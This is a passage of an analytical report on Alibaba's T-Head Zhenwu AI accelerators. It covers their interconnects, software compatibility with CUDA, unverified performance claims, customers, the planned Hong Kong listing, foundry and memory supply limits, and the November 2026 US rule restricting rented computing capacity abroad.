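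At each training step, every group of chips calculates a correction for each weight and exchanges the corrections with the other groups over the interconnect. For a model with 32 billion weights, the corrections total 64 GB at 16 bits each. Sending them takes at least 91 milliseconds at 700 GB per second, or 53 milliseconds at 1,200 GB per second.

### Joining chips into supernodes

A supernode is a set of accelerators connected by links so fast that software can treat them as one very large chip, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*. It is useful for models that don't fit on a single chip. Each chip computes part of a layer, and the chips must combine their results before the next layer can start, so slow links leave them idle.

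Direct links between chips become less useful as the group grows. If sixteen 810Es were all linked directly to one another, each would divide its 700 GB per second among 15 neighbours, leaving about 47 GB per second for each pair. With the M890, T-Head introduced a separate switching chip, the ICN Switch 1.0. Each accelerator sends its data to switches, which can pass it to any other accelerator at full speed. One switch handles 25.6 terabits per second, or 400 gigabits per second for each of 64 accelerators. Eight switches in parallel would give every M890 its full 800 GB per second, if that figure counts both directions.

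Alibaba also introduced the Panjiu AL128, a rack containing 128 M890s, and described its bandwidth as petabyte-per-second scale. The chips' links total only about a tenth of a petabyte per second, so Alibaba must have been counting something else as well, perhaps memory bandwidth.

In August 2026 Alibaba Cloud began renting out 64-chip M890 supernodes in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It said they could handle models of up to 10 trillion parameters. The 64 chips have 9,216 GB of memory in total, so a model of that size would fit easily at 4 bits per weight but not at 8. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, fits even at 16 bits.

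Alibaba says a cluster of V900s could have up to 500,000 chips. It would consist of many supernodes connected by a slower data-centre network, and its useful output would depend on how much time the chips spend waiting for data. *阿里自封「真武V900」中國最強AI晶片！一場提前兩季的量產豪賭* (2026), in the Taiwanese finance magazine 理財周刊, points out that 500,000 chips running at 30 percent of their capacity would do less work than 300,000 running at 60 percent.

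### Running code written for Nvidia

T-Head built its software, called SAIL, to accept code written for CUDA. Many developers never write CUDA but use PyTorch or a similar framework, which calls Nvidia's libraries for arithmetic and for communication between chips. T-Head publishes modified copies of PyTorch and of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models. It also provides substitutes for most functions in Nvidia's libraries, under the same names. A program that uses only these functions may need few changes.

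Developers who have written their own CUDA routines must recompile the source code with T-Head's compiler to run them on Zhenwu chips. The compiler accepts code up to CUDA version 12.9, according to Alibaba Cloud. Programs already compiled for Nvidia's GPUs do not work, according to Alibaba Cloud's programming guide, *PPU编程指南 (v1.4)*. A customer therefore needs the source code, or a T-Head version, of every component it uses.

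Code that compiles can still run slowly or give wrong results. Some routines use Nvidia's low-level instruction language, PTX, which T-Head only partly supports. Alibaba Cloud's list of known problems in versions 1.5.2 and 1.5.3 of the software included incorrect answers from one of SGLang's interfaces and random hangs when several servers exchanged more than 16,000 tokens. Bugs like these are common in young software, but a customer moving from Nvidia has to find and work around them.

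T-Head made SAIL open source in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to The Next Web's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC*, T-Head said programmers could adapt SAIL to a mainstream framework in under seven days. That estimate doesn't include adapting a customer's own routines. Outside engineers can now fix faults in the code themselves. Huawei open-sourced its equivalent software in 2025, but CUDA still has far more libraries and users than either.

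### Does the 810E match the H20?

Most of the praise for the 810E's performance comes from unnamed sources. TechNode (2026) cited "industry insiders" who said that the chip is comparable to Nvidia's H20 and that some upgraded versions surpass the A100. TrendForce reported that T-Head's website lists the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth, but attributed the comparisons with Nvidia's chips to others.

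Caixin Global placed the chip between the A800 and the H20. The A800 has about twice the H20's computing power but half its memory speed, so a chip between them could be better or worse than an H20, depending on the job.

On paper, the 810E has the same amount of memory as the H20 and about three quarters of its interconnect bandwidth. But T-Head has not published the chip's memory bandwidth or computing power, which matter most for inference and training.

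The 810E's memory type, HBM2e, allows a rough estimate of its bandwidth. HBM2e usually comes in 16 GB stacks that each deliver at most about 460 GB per second. Six stacks would give the 810E its 96 GB and about 2.8 terabytes per second, compared with 4.0 for the H20. It would then need 23 milliseconds to read a 64 GB model and could give a single user up to 43 tokens per second, compared with 62 from an H20. The 810E is therefore unlikely to match the H20 in inference for a single user, though it could catch up when serving many users at once. It may well beat the H20 in training, as even the A100, from 2020, can.

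### Is the V900 China's most powerful AI chip?

At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2026, Eddie Wu called the V900 the "most powerful AI chip in China today" and said it had three times the performance of the M890 (Chan, 2026, *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*). In November, when nobody could yet buy the V900, Alibaba Cloud made the narrower claim that it was the most powerful Chinese-designed chip.

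T-Head has not published even a theoretical number of operations per second for the V900 (Downing, 2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*). 理財周刊 lists memory bandwidth, power consumption and manufacturing process as also missing, and found no standard third-party test. Huawei has published much more about its rival Ascend 960DT, including 288 GB of memory at 9.6 terabytes per second and interconnect bandwidth of 2.2 terabytes per second. The V900 has 216 GB of memory and interconnect bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. Huawei puts the 960DT's computing power at 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 4,000 trillion at 4 bits.

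The V900 could still have more computing power than Huawei's 960DT, but Alibaba's figures are too vague to confirm it. Alibaba says that the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E and the V900 three times that of the M890, but doesn't specify the number format. Assuming the 810E matches the H20's 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the V900 would reach 1,332 trillion if both comparisons use 16-bit numbers. It would then probably reach about 2,660 trillion at 8 bits, more than the 960DT. But if Alibaba compared the M890's 4-bit speed with the 810E's 16-bit speed, the V900 would reach only 1,332 trillion at 4 bits, a third of Huawei's figure for the 960DT.

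T-Head published a peak rate for the Hanguang 800 and entered the chip in MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules. It has disclosed less about the M890, which customers can already rent. TechRadar found hardly any benchmarks for it and no figures for price or power consumption. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China's NVIDIA alternative push hardens* describes the M890 as a competitor to Nvidia's H100 generation, not to the newer Blackwell chips. The comparison is plausible for memory, since the M890 has slightly more than an H200, but there is no public evidence about its computing power.

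### Who uses the chips

T-Head's sales figures are easier to find than its test results. In March 2026 Wu said T-Head had delivered more than 470,000 chips and had annualised revenue of over 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), according to *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO* (杨, 2026). By April it had delivered 560,000 Zhenwu chips.

The research firm IDC ranked T-Head second among Chinese suppliers of AI accelerators in 2025, with about 265,000 chips to Huawei's 812,000. A source told Caixin Global (2026) that the PPU was the most-shipped Chinese GPU that year, which is consistent with IDC's ranking because Huawei's Ascend chips are not GPUs.

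The number of chips alone does not show how much computing power they provide. Almost all of the 560,000 must have been 810Es or earlier versions, since the M890 did not launch until May. If each equals an H20, together they match about 84,000 H200s, not much more than the 75,000 chips that Washington had approved for Alibaba by that month. If each equals an A100, the figure is about 177,000. Either way, T-Head has supplied far more computing power than the H200s that actually reached the mainland.

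More than 60 percent of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud serve outside customers, according to Wu. The number of customers had passed 650 by June 2026, up from just over 400 in January. They include the electricity company State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker XPeng. Quartz (2026) reported that in April Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data centre with 10,000 Zhenwu chips in Shaoguan, Guangdong province, and that they expect to expand it to 100,000 chips.

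There is clearer evidence that Qwen uses the chips for inference than for training. M890 supernodes run the commercial services of Qwen3.8-Max and of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. T-Head says it has optimised the 810E for training Qwen models as well as running them, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had begun to train smaller models on its own chips. When Alibaba introduced Qwen3.7-Max alongside the M890 in May 2026, it did not say which chips had trained the model. Analysts cited by Chan said that companies training the most advanced models in China often rely on Nvidia.

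### The Hong Kong listing

In 2023 Alibaba cited the chip controls as a reason not to list its cloud business. By 2026 the same controls were helping T-Head, because they drove customers towards Chinese chips and made investors eager to buy shares in the companies that design them. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, filed for a Hong Kong listing on 2 January 2026, and reports of a similar plan for T-Head followed that month. In June Alibaba tripled T-Head's registered capital, the first time it had added capital in over three years, according to *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026).

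T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO on 11 September, and Alibaba disclosed the filing on 10 November. The Hong Kong exchange has cleared Alibaba to spin off the unit but has not yet approved the listing, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026).

Alibaba argues that a listing would let investors value T-Head separately and let T-Head raise its own money through shares, bonds and bank loans. It also expects the listing to raise T-Head's profile with customers, suppliers and potential partners. This could help T-Head sell to other cloud companies, which may hesitate to depend on a chip supplier owned by a competitor. But T-Head will remain a subsidiary under Alibaba's control, so a listing would only partly reassure them. Control also lets Alibaba keep chips, cloud and models in one group, which the full cloud spin-off planned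 in 2023 would have partly broken up.

Alibaba has not settled the size or structure of the offering. Reuters reported in November that T-Head planned to raise $2 billion to $3 billion in 2027. Because the filing is confidential, T-Head's profits, research spending, main suppliers and share of revenue from Alibaba remain unknown. If most of the 10 billion yuan comes from its sister company, Alibaba Cloud, T-Head's income depends more on its parent's budget than the list of 650 customers suggests.

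## What limits Alibaba's computing supply: factories, memory and rented capacity abroad

T-Head designs chips but has no factory, so it depends on a foundry to make the Zhenwu processors and on memory makers for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. US export rules restrict both. Alibaba could ease a shortage at home by renting Nvidia chips abroad, but a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for large rentals of this kind. That same day, Alibaba warned that its cloud business might grow more slowly in 2027.

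### Who makes the Zhenwu chips

TSMC made the Hanguang 800. According to Goreja (2025), in *Alibaba develops new AI chip*, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Alibaba was testing a more versatile inference chip made by a Chinese manufacturer. Alibaba has not named the foundry. Zuhair, in *Alibaba Reportedly Develops New AI Chip To Counter NVIDIA’s Uncertainty*, suggested that SMIC, China's largest foundry, may have made it using its 7-nanometre process.

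The chip in the Journal's report may have been the Zhenwu 810E, which appeared on Chinese television the following month, or a later chip, perhaps the M890. T-Head's roadmap dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024, so it would hardly still have been in testing unless T-Head had moved its production to China from a foreign foundry. In early 2024 TSMC could still make a 7-nanometre AI chip for a Chinese customer if the chip stayed below the US limits. A chip with the H20's computing power and die size would have qualified, but one that matched the A100 would not. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nanometres or finer.

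There is stronger evidence that a Chinese foundry makes the M890. The Next Web reported that T-Head uses a process that Chinese foundries can run without US-controlled lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. "US-controlled" equipment here probably means extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch company ASML has never been allowed to sell to China. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines still rely on older ASML machines.

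### The foundry rule

A foundry builds a chip from its customer's design and may not know how powerful the finished product will be. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how customers could exploit this. They could understate a chip's performance, sometimes under contracts that stopped the foundry from examining the design file. They could also order a less powerful chip and have another company package it into a product that exceeds export limits. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

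The January 2025 rule therefore put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip they handle made at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer belongs in the upper tier of the control and needs a licence. They must also presume that the chip is for data centres, which matters because the licence requirement excludes some chips meant for other uses, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

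The earlier rule gave manufacturers three ways to overcome the presumption. The November 2026 rule withdrew two of them for designers based in China or with a parent headquartered there.

| What overcomes the presumption | Available for T-Head's chips from January 2025? | Available since 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved or authorised the designer | No | No |
| The foundry packages the chip outside China and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Yes | No |
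| A packaging company approved by BIS confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Yes | No |

BIS excludes companies with Chinese headquarters from the first route because they might be pressured to give foundries false information. It closed the other two to designers in several other countries as well, including Singapore and Malaysia. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes how the evasion BIS had in mind could work. A Chinese-owned shell company in South-East Asia could split an AI chip into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, then order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

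The November change probably makes little difference to Zhenwu chips, even at a foreign foundry. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors, so a comparable Zhenwu chip would already have been over the 30-billion limit. The change matters more for T-Head's smaller products, such as storage controllers. A foreign foundry could previously make these at 16 nanometres or finer without a licence if it confirmed that the transistor count was below the limit, and now it can't.

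If SMIC makes the Zhenwu chips, the presumption has little practical effect. SMIC uses American equipment, so BIS can claim authority over the chips it makes. In May 2025 the agency warned companies that, for this reason, using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could break US rules. But this has not stopped Chinese foundries from supplying Chinese customers. US controls on its equipment matter more to SMIC.

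### SMIC's capacity and its other customers

SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020 and cannot buy EUV machines. To make 7-nanometre chips, it prints the finest layers in several passes with older equipment. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect, so SMIC gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer.

A standard wafer has room for about 64 chips the size of the H20's processor. The foundry gets 19 usable chips per wafer if 30 percent work and 38 if 60 percent do. If T-Head's chips were that size, the 265,000 accelerators it shipped in 2025 would take about 14,000 wafers at the lower yield and 7,000 at the higher one. T-Head has not published its chips' size or yield, but the example shows why better yields can add as much supply as a new production line.

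SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes yields on SMIC's 7-nanometre processes as poor. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators and Kirin phone processors, as well as chips for Cambricon, a Chinese designer that supplies ByteDance. Huawei shipped about three times as many accelerators as T-Head in 2025 and uses more of this capacity. It is building its own factories, which SemiAnalysis expects will free capacity at SMIC for designers such as Cambricon. If T-Head is a SMIC customer, it could benefit too, though it would have to compete with Cambricon for that capacity.

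### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory stack (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). Each HBM2e stack in Alibaba's 810E chip delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or 4.2 per square millimetre. HBM3 is faster still, so both types need an export licence. The control also covers Korean-made memory because its makers use American technology.

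If each 810E has six 16 GB HBM stacks, the 560,000 Zhenwu chips that T-Head had delivered by April 2026 contain about 3.4 million stacks. T-Head has not said who made the stacks. Some may have come from stockpiles built up before the ban. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Baidu, were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, mostly HBM2e. Stockpiled HBM2e would not help T-Head make the M890, which uses HBM3.

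The main Chinese alternative is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked to make HBM. According to press reports in 2025, CXMT aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. Alibaba owned just under 4 percent of CXMT when CXMT published its prospectus for a Shanghai listing in December 2025. That stake is too small to let Alibaba direct CXMT's output, and other Chinese chip designers need the same memory. Huawei is less exposed because it has developed its own HBM.

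### The "second-generation" chip

On 20 August 2026 Eddie Wu said that T-Head's second-generation chip would begin tape-out and production in the second half of the year, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out* (2026). Tape-out is when a designer sends the finished design to the foundry. Wu cannot have meant the M890, because Alibaba Cloud was already selling M890 supernodes in volume.

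Wu almost certainly meant the V900, which T-Head unveiled a month later. Alibaba promised that the second-generation chip would have more computing power and interconnect bandwidth, and the V900's links are 50 percent faster than the M890's. The V900 is the third Zhenwu chip, but Wu may have counted the 810E and M890 as one generation.

The V900's schedule is also feasible but tight. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) reports that mass production and sales should begin in the first quarter of 2027. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced foundry, and T-Head then has to test the first chips. If it finds a serious fault, it must correct the design and wait for new wafers, which would push volume production well past March.

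### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any hardware. It rents servers from a data-centre owner there, sends its code and training data over the internet, and downloads the finished weights. Alibaba needs a US licence to put controlled chips in its own foreign data centres, but a local or American owner could buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba.

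Renting was legal because BIS did not treat it as exporting. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, so a data centre could serve customers in countries it could not ship the chips to.

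The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. Its unnamed sources said that the practice had increased after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, and that the companies usually leased capacity from non-Chinese owners. Alibaba has not disclosed how much capacity it rents or which Qwen models it trained abroad. A Megaspeed subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex, but this does not show that Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips.

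### The November 2026 rule on data centres

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so Alibaba cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. BIS will consider licence applications case by case. The rule's stated purpose is to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on shipping chips. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to BIS (2026).

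"Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, the US measure of computing power. The TPP of one H100 is 989 × 16 = 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre therefore needs a licence once it provides Chinese companies with 759 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

At 40 percent of their peak rate, 758 H100s would take about 74 days to train a model with 32 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Training on that scale is still possible without a licence. The same chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their models.

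BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so if Alibaba rented 700 chips at each of several linked sites, they would be counted together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training a large model across several sites requires such a network. Inference is easier to divide because each site can hold its own copy of the model and answer its own users, but balancing requests between the sites would probably make them linked.

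The licence requirement also applies when an owner bought its chips for other customers and later decides to rent them to Chinese companies. It covers American chips installed in foreign-made servers too. But BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, so Alibaba can keep using foreign data centres to recommend products to shoppers on its international sites, however much computing that takes.

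Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. BIS says that those continuing without one may "face future export restrictions". For an owner that wants to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips, that could be far worse than losing one tenant. Morrison Foerster also note that BIS makes contestable claims about the legality of some earlier rentals, which gives owners another reason to be cautious. The rule is already in force, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

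A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. It applies even to data centres with no Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions, but they still need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Alibaba already needed licences for chips in its own data centres in these countries, so the change mainly affects companies that might rent computing capacity to it. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

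### How Alibaba and Tencent responded

On the day the rule took effect, Alibaba reported that its AI and cloud revenue had risen 53 percent from a year earlier, to 61.0 billion yuan ($9.1 billion). Revenue from external customers rose 64 percent, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). On the earnings call, Wu said that the new rules would affect the following year's products and services and that the supply chain remained uncertain. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that cloud growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent, then recover to 50 percent or more by 2028.

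Alibaba's cloud revenue in the July-to-September quarter was equivalent to about 244 billion yuan a year. The slowdown would leave annual revenue 20 billion to 56 billion yuan ($3 billion to $8 billion) lower than another year of 53 percent growth would. Wu's warning is also the best public evidence that Alibaba depends on computing abroad, since the rule does little to change what the company can import or make in China.

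Alibaba kept its target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue by 2030. If the whole cloud business grew only 30 percent a year, it would take in about $104 billion a year by late 2030. Part of that would come from Alibaba's other businesses, so meeting the external target would require at least some of the recovery Wu predicted.

Wu expects that recovery to come from Chinese chips. T-Head's production should ramp up in 2027 or 2028, and Wu said that domestic computing was developing faster than Alibaba had expected. In Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), he describes domestic computing as the future main source of cloud growth. These forecasts depend on foundry capacity and memory that Alibaba does not control, and the company has given no production target that investors could use to check them.

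In September, Alibaba announced a plan to have 20 gigawatts of cloud data centres by 2032 (TechNode, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*, 2026). On the November call, Wu said the company might lower its long-term target for building computing capacity, according to 凤凰网, but he did not give a new figure. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) also reported that the 20-gigawatt plan might shrink until Alibaba's own chips were available.

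The original plan's 20 gigawatts would run about 14 million Zhenwu chips, or 25 times as many as T-Head had delivered by April 2026. This assumes that the chips take all the power and that each uses as much as an H100, which is about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. The real number would be lower because ordinary servers will take some of the power and future chips may use more, but it would still be far above T-Head's output so far.

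Wu said it was too early to know how the rules would affect Qwen's training, but that T-Head's current chips "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of very large models. In August Alibaba had said only that it believed the second-generation chip could support large-model training, and that chip was still not in volume production in November. The M890 may well be able to train such models, but Alibaba has not named a leading Qwen model that it trained entirely on T-Head chips, or said how long such a training run would take.

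Tencent, which reported its results a day earlier, expected the opposite. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no impact on the cloud business because it mainly runs inference, and a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips was enough for that. But its president, Martin Lau, said training the next Hunyuan model would now take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". In 2023 Lau had expected the cloud business to suffer rather than model training.

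Tencent's account makes technical sense, because a provider can spread inference over many small groups of chips, while training uses large single clusters, which the new rule makes hardest to rent. Alibaba faces the same difficulty in training Qwen and has a much larger cloud business to supply. If Chinese chips arrive more slowly than Wu expects, Alibaba will have to choose between training its own models and serving the customers who provide its fastest-growing revenue.
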